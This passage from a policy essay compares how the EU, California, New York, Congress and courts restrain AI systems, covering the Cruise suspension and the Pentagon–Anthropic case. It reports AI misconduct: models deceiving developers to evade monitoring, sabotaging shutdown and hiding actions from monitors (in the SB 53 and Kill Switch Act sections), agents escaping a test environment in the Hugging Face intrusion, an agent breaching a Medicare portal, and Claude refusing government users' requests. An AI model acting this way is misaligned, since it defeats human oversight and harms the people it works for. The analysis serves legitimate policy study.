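The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses all of these triggers. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

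A model that crosses the threshold can still be deployed, but its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, normally have 15 days to report one. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for an infrastructure disruption. Because the definition depends on harm, it might not cover a case like the Medicare breach, which exposed no patient records.

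Under the EU AI Act, authorities can restrict an AI system because of the risk it poses, even if it has hurt nobody. A national authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Article 82 also lets the authority require action on a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. As with quarantine, the company need not have done anything wrong. However, the authority must first evaluate the particular system, and the Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

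For general-purpose models, the Commission itself can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. Under a Commission proposal of November 2025, they would start by December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

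### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

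Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this deception even if nobody is hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

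Neither California's law nor New York's lets an agency order a developer to stop running a model. California can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that reported an alarming incident on time and kept to its published plan could lawfully leave the model running.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law fills that gap. Members of Congress have proposed several, which differ in whether the government would act before or after an incident.

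| Proposal | Trigger | Restraint | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model's abilities and evaluation results | Reports and outside audits; the government could block a dangerous model | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators' findings and the growth of capabilities | The government could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
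| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Introduced in the House in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | A ban, with a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September |

None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

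The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that developers of the largest models would have to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The original draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

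Transformer reported that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on release, because developers would need the regulator's explicit approval. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then open-weight models may have caught up with today's leading closed ones.

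The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar blueprint, warns that an approval requirement would be only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. An agency with too few staff must either delay safe models or approve models it has not properly examined.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict AI systems based on capability alone. The precursor traits it covers are features of a system, not its conduct, so a developer could break the law with a model that had never misbehaved. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

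### A kill switch that needs an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is closest to the conduct-based approach, because the secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Which companies the act covers depends on proxies: the model's training compute must have cost more than $100 million, and the company must earn at least $500 million a year from the model.

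Some of these incidents involve great harm, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended also count, even if they cause no harm. The last of these is very broad and might cover an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

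The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* suggests that the law might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion that prompted it. The government could have argued that it did apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so lawyers could have disputed the point while the agents were still running. The exclusion would be clearer if it covered only harm that stays inside the test.

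A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. This review would be quick, but the secretary who issued the order would also be the first to review it, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

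Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. His doubt about speed is fair for an attack that lasts minutes, but weaker for the Hugging Face case, in which agents misbehaved for more than two months. Officials in that case would have lacked information, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it.

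### California suspends Cruise

Regulators of driverless cars already have the power to stop an autonomous system, and California used it after the crash on 2 October 2023 that led to the Cruise recall. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, with immediate effect.

The DMV concluded from the cars' performance that they were not safe for public operation, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had shown officials a video the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned from another agency that the car had then moved again with the pedestrian underneath. The DMV received the full footage on 13 October.

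Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing the full video. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it, and relied on the video to show it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

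The suspension was well matched to the evidence in some respects. Like the recall, it covered the whole driverless fleet, but it let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver. It did not affect Waymo, a competitor with similar technology that had not had such a crash. The dispute over disclosure gave the DMV a separate reason to act, because it could not rely on any assurance from Cruise that the fault was fixed if it could not trust the company's account of the crash.

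The suspension had no end date, and the company had to satisfy the DMV before it could return. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Before 2026, California's DMV had few formal options between leaving a permit alone and suspending it. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Rules the DMV adopted in 2026 let it impose narrower limits itself, such as on fleet size, driving area, speed and weather conditions. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This lets the DMV build a record of minor violations and respond before a serious crash.

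### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Cruise lost its permits after a crash. Anthropic lost access to US defence work because of what the Pentagon thought it might do.

The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

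On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as a law against covert attacks, not open disputes over contract terms.

The government based its prediction on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could do neither. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

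The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt this. She said Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public, which gave no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

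Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. A short exchange could have corrected the mistake about access. The statute also requires the secretary to explain why milder measures would not work. Hegseth asserted that none were available, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them, even though the Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude.

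A month later the other court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. On this reading, Anthropic's motive did not matter because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product.

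The majority cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also found that prompt notice after the exclusion was enough, and that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

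By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The law firm adds that Anthropic had already resolved the earlier refusals. Lin had attributed one such problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and had seen no sign of malice or carelessness.

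Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but the judges also treated prediction differently. Lin wanted evidence that this company was likely to commit sabotage. The majority found it enough that the company could change the model and was known to be willing to restrict it. That is a sensible standard for a buyer, because an army that needs a system to work is no better off if the supplier had honourable reasons for the restriction that made it fail. The standard is harder to defend for a designation that also stops other companies from using Claude in their defence work. A limit that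 a supplier announces is also less dangerous than a hidden one, because the buyer can test for it and use another product where the limit matters.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, as does Lin's injunction against the other designation.

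### Liability after harm or regulation before it

In both the Cruise and Anthropic cases, officials stopped something. A government can instead let companies act as they choose and make them pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four conditions that determine which method works better.

**Who knows more about the risk.** If companies understand their activities better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose the right precautions, while a regulator may demand the wrong ones. AI developers have the logs, the models and the staff who built them. Even AISI, one of the best-equipped public testers, underestimated how soon a model would break into its Zero Energy network. But developers can also lack information. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach for weeks. A government may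 also know more about some dangers, such as the weaknesses of its own power grid. On balance, this condition favours liability for ordinary office work and a larger role for regulators where the risk is cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million, and society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less. The developer's own expected loss is at most $1 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that. This favours regulation where an agent could cause a disaster, particularly if the developer or operator is small, but it matters much less for harms the company could easily pay for, such as a wrongly sent invoice.

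Victims may not sue because they don't know who harmed them, or because the harm is spread so thinly that nobody finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI agents make both problems worse. The Australian government did not detect the Medicare breach, and an owner who had to delete some spam from a website would probably not sue. If victims trace only one harmful act in four, a company expects to pay for a quarter of the damage it does. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the damage, but only against a company that can afford it. Reporting rules also help, because victims can learn from the reports whom to sue.

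Liability generally costs less to run than regulation, because courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. For AI, the cost of regulation depends on whom the government regulates. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers, which one agency could supervise. Supervising every business that runs an AI agent would cost far more.

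Shavell concluded that neither regulation nor liability is usually good enough alone. A regulator's standard will be too weak for some companies, so he thought that meeting it should not automatically protect a company from paying for harm. This answers part of Thierer's objection, because a developer that met the government's baseline would still have a reason to do better. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly wants liability for severe harm to back up other rules, but says nobody has yet turned that principle into a workable standard.

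### Regulating uses or capabilities

Shavell's conditions help determine when the law should act. People also disagree about whether the law should act on the model or on how someone uses it.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues for regulating how AI models are used. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A law that required such a guarantee would in effect forbid the public release of powerful models. Governments and a few large companies would still have them, and Howard considers that concentration of power a danger in itself.

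Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more technical reason in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A criminal who wants a fraudulent email can ask a model for an ordinary business message and add the malicious link afterwards. Nothing in the request reveals the crime, so the model can't refuse the harmful requests without also refusing legitimate ones. They would rely more on other defences, such as filters on incoming email.

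The best reply is that a harmful use requires a malicious or careless user, but an AI agent can do damage without one. The person who started the Medicare task wanted information about public spending on medicines, so a law against harmful uses would not have prohibited the task. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that the portal should have been harder to enter. But the same model can try thousands of portals, and their owners cannot all improve security as fast as new models are released.

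In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argue for acting on a model's capabilities because it is risky to wait for a harmful use. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, and developers cannot reliably stop people from using a deployed model for harm. Capabilities also spread, because people can copy or steal a model and others can build a similar one. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and perhaps licences for the most capable models.

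Critics answer that the same ability is often both dangerous and useful, as with Mythos's skill at finding security flaws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He said the bill applied to large models even when they performed basic tasks, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

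Each objection is strongest against an outright ban and weaker against a duty to test a capable model or to check who is using its most dangerous functions. The two approaches also do not cover everything a law could act on. For example, a law could require operators to limit an agent's permissions, which are neither a capability of the model nor a use that a person has chosen.
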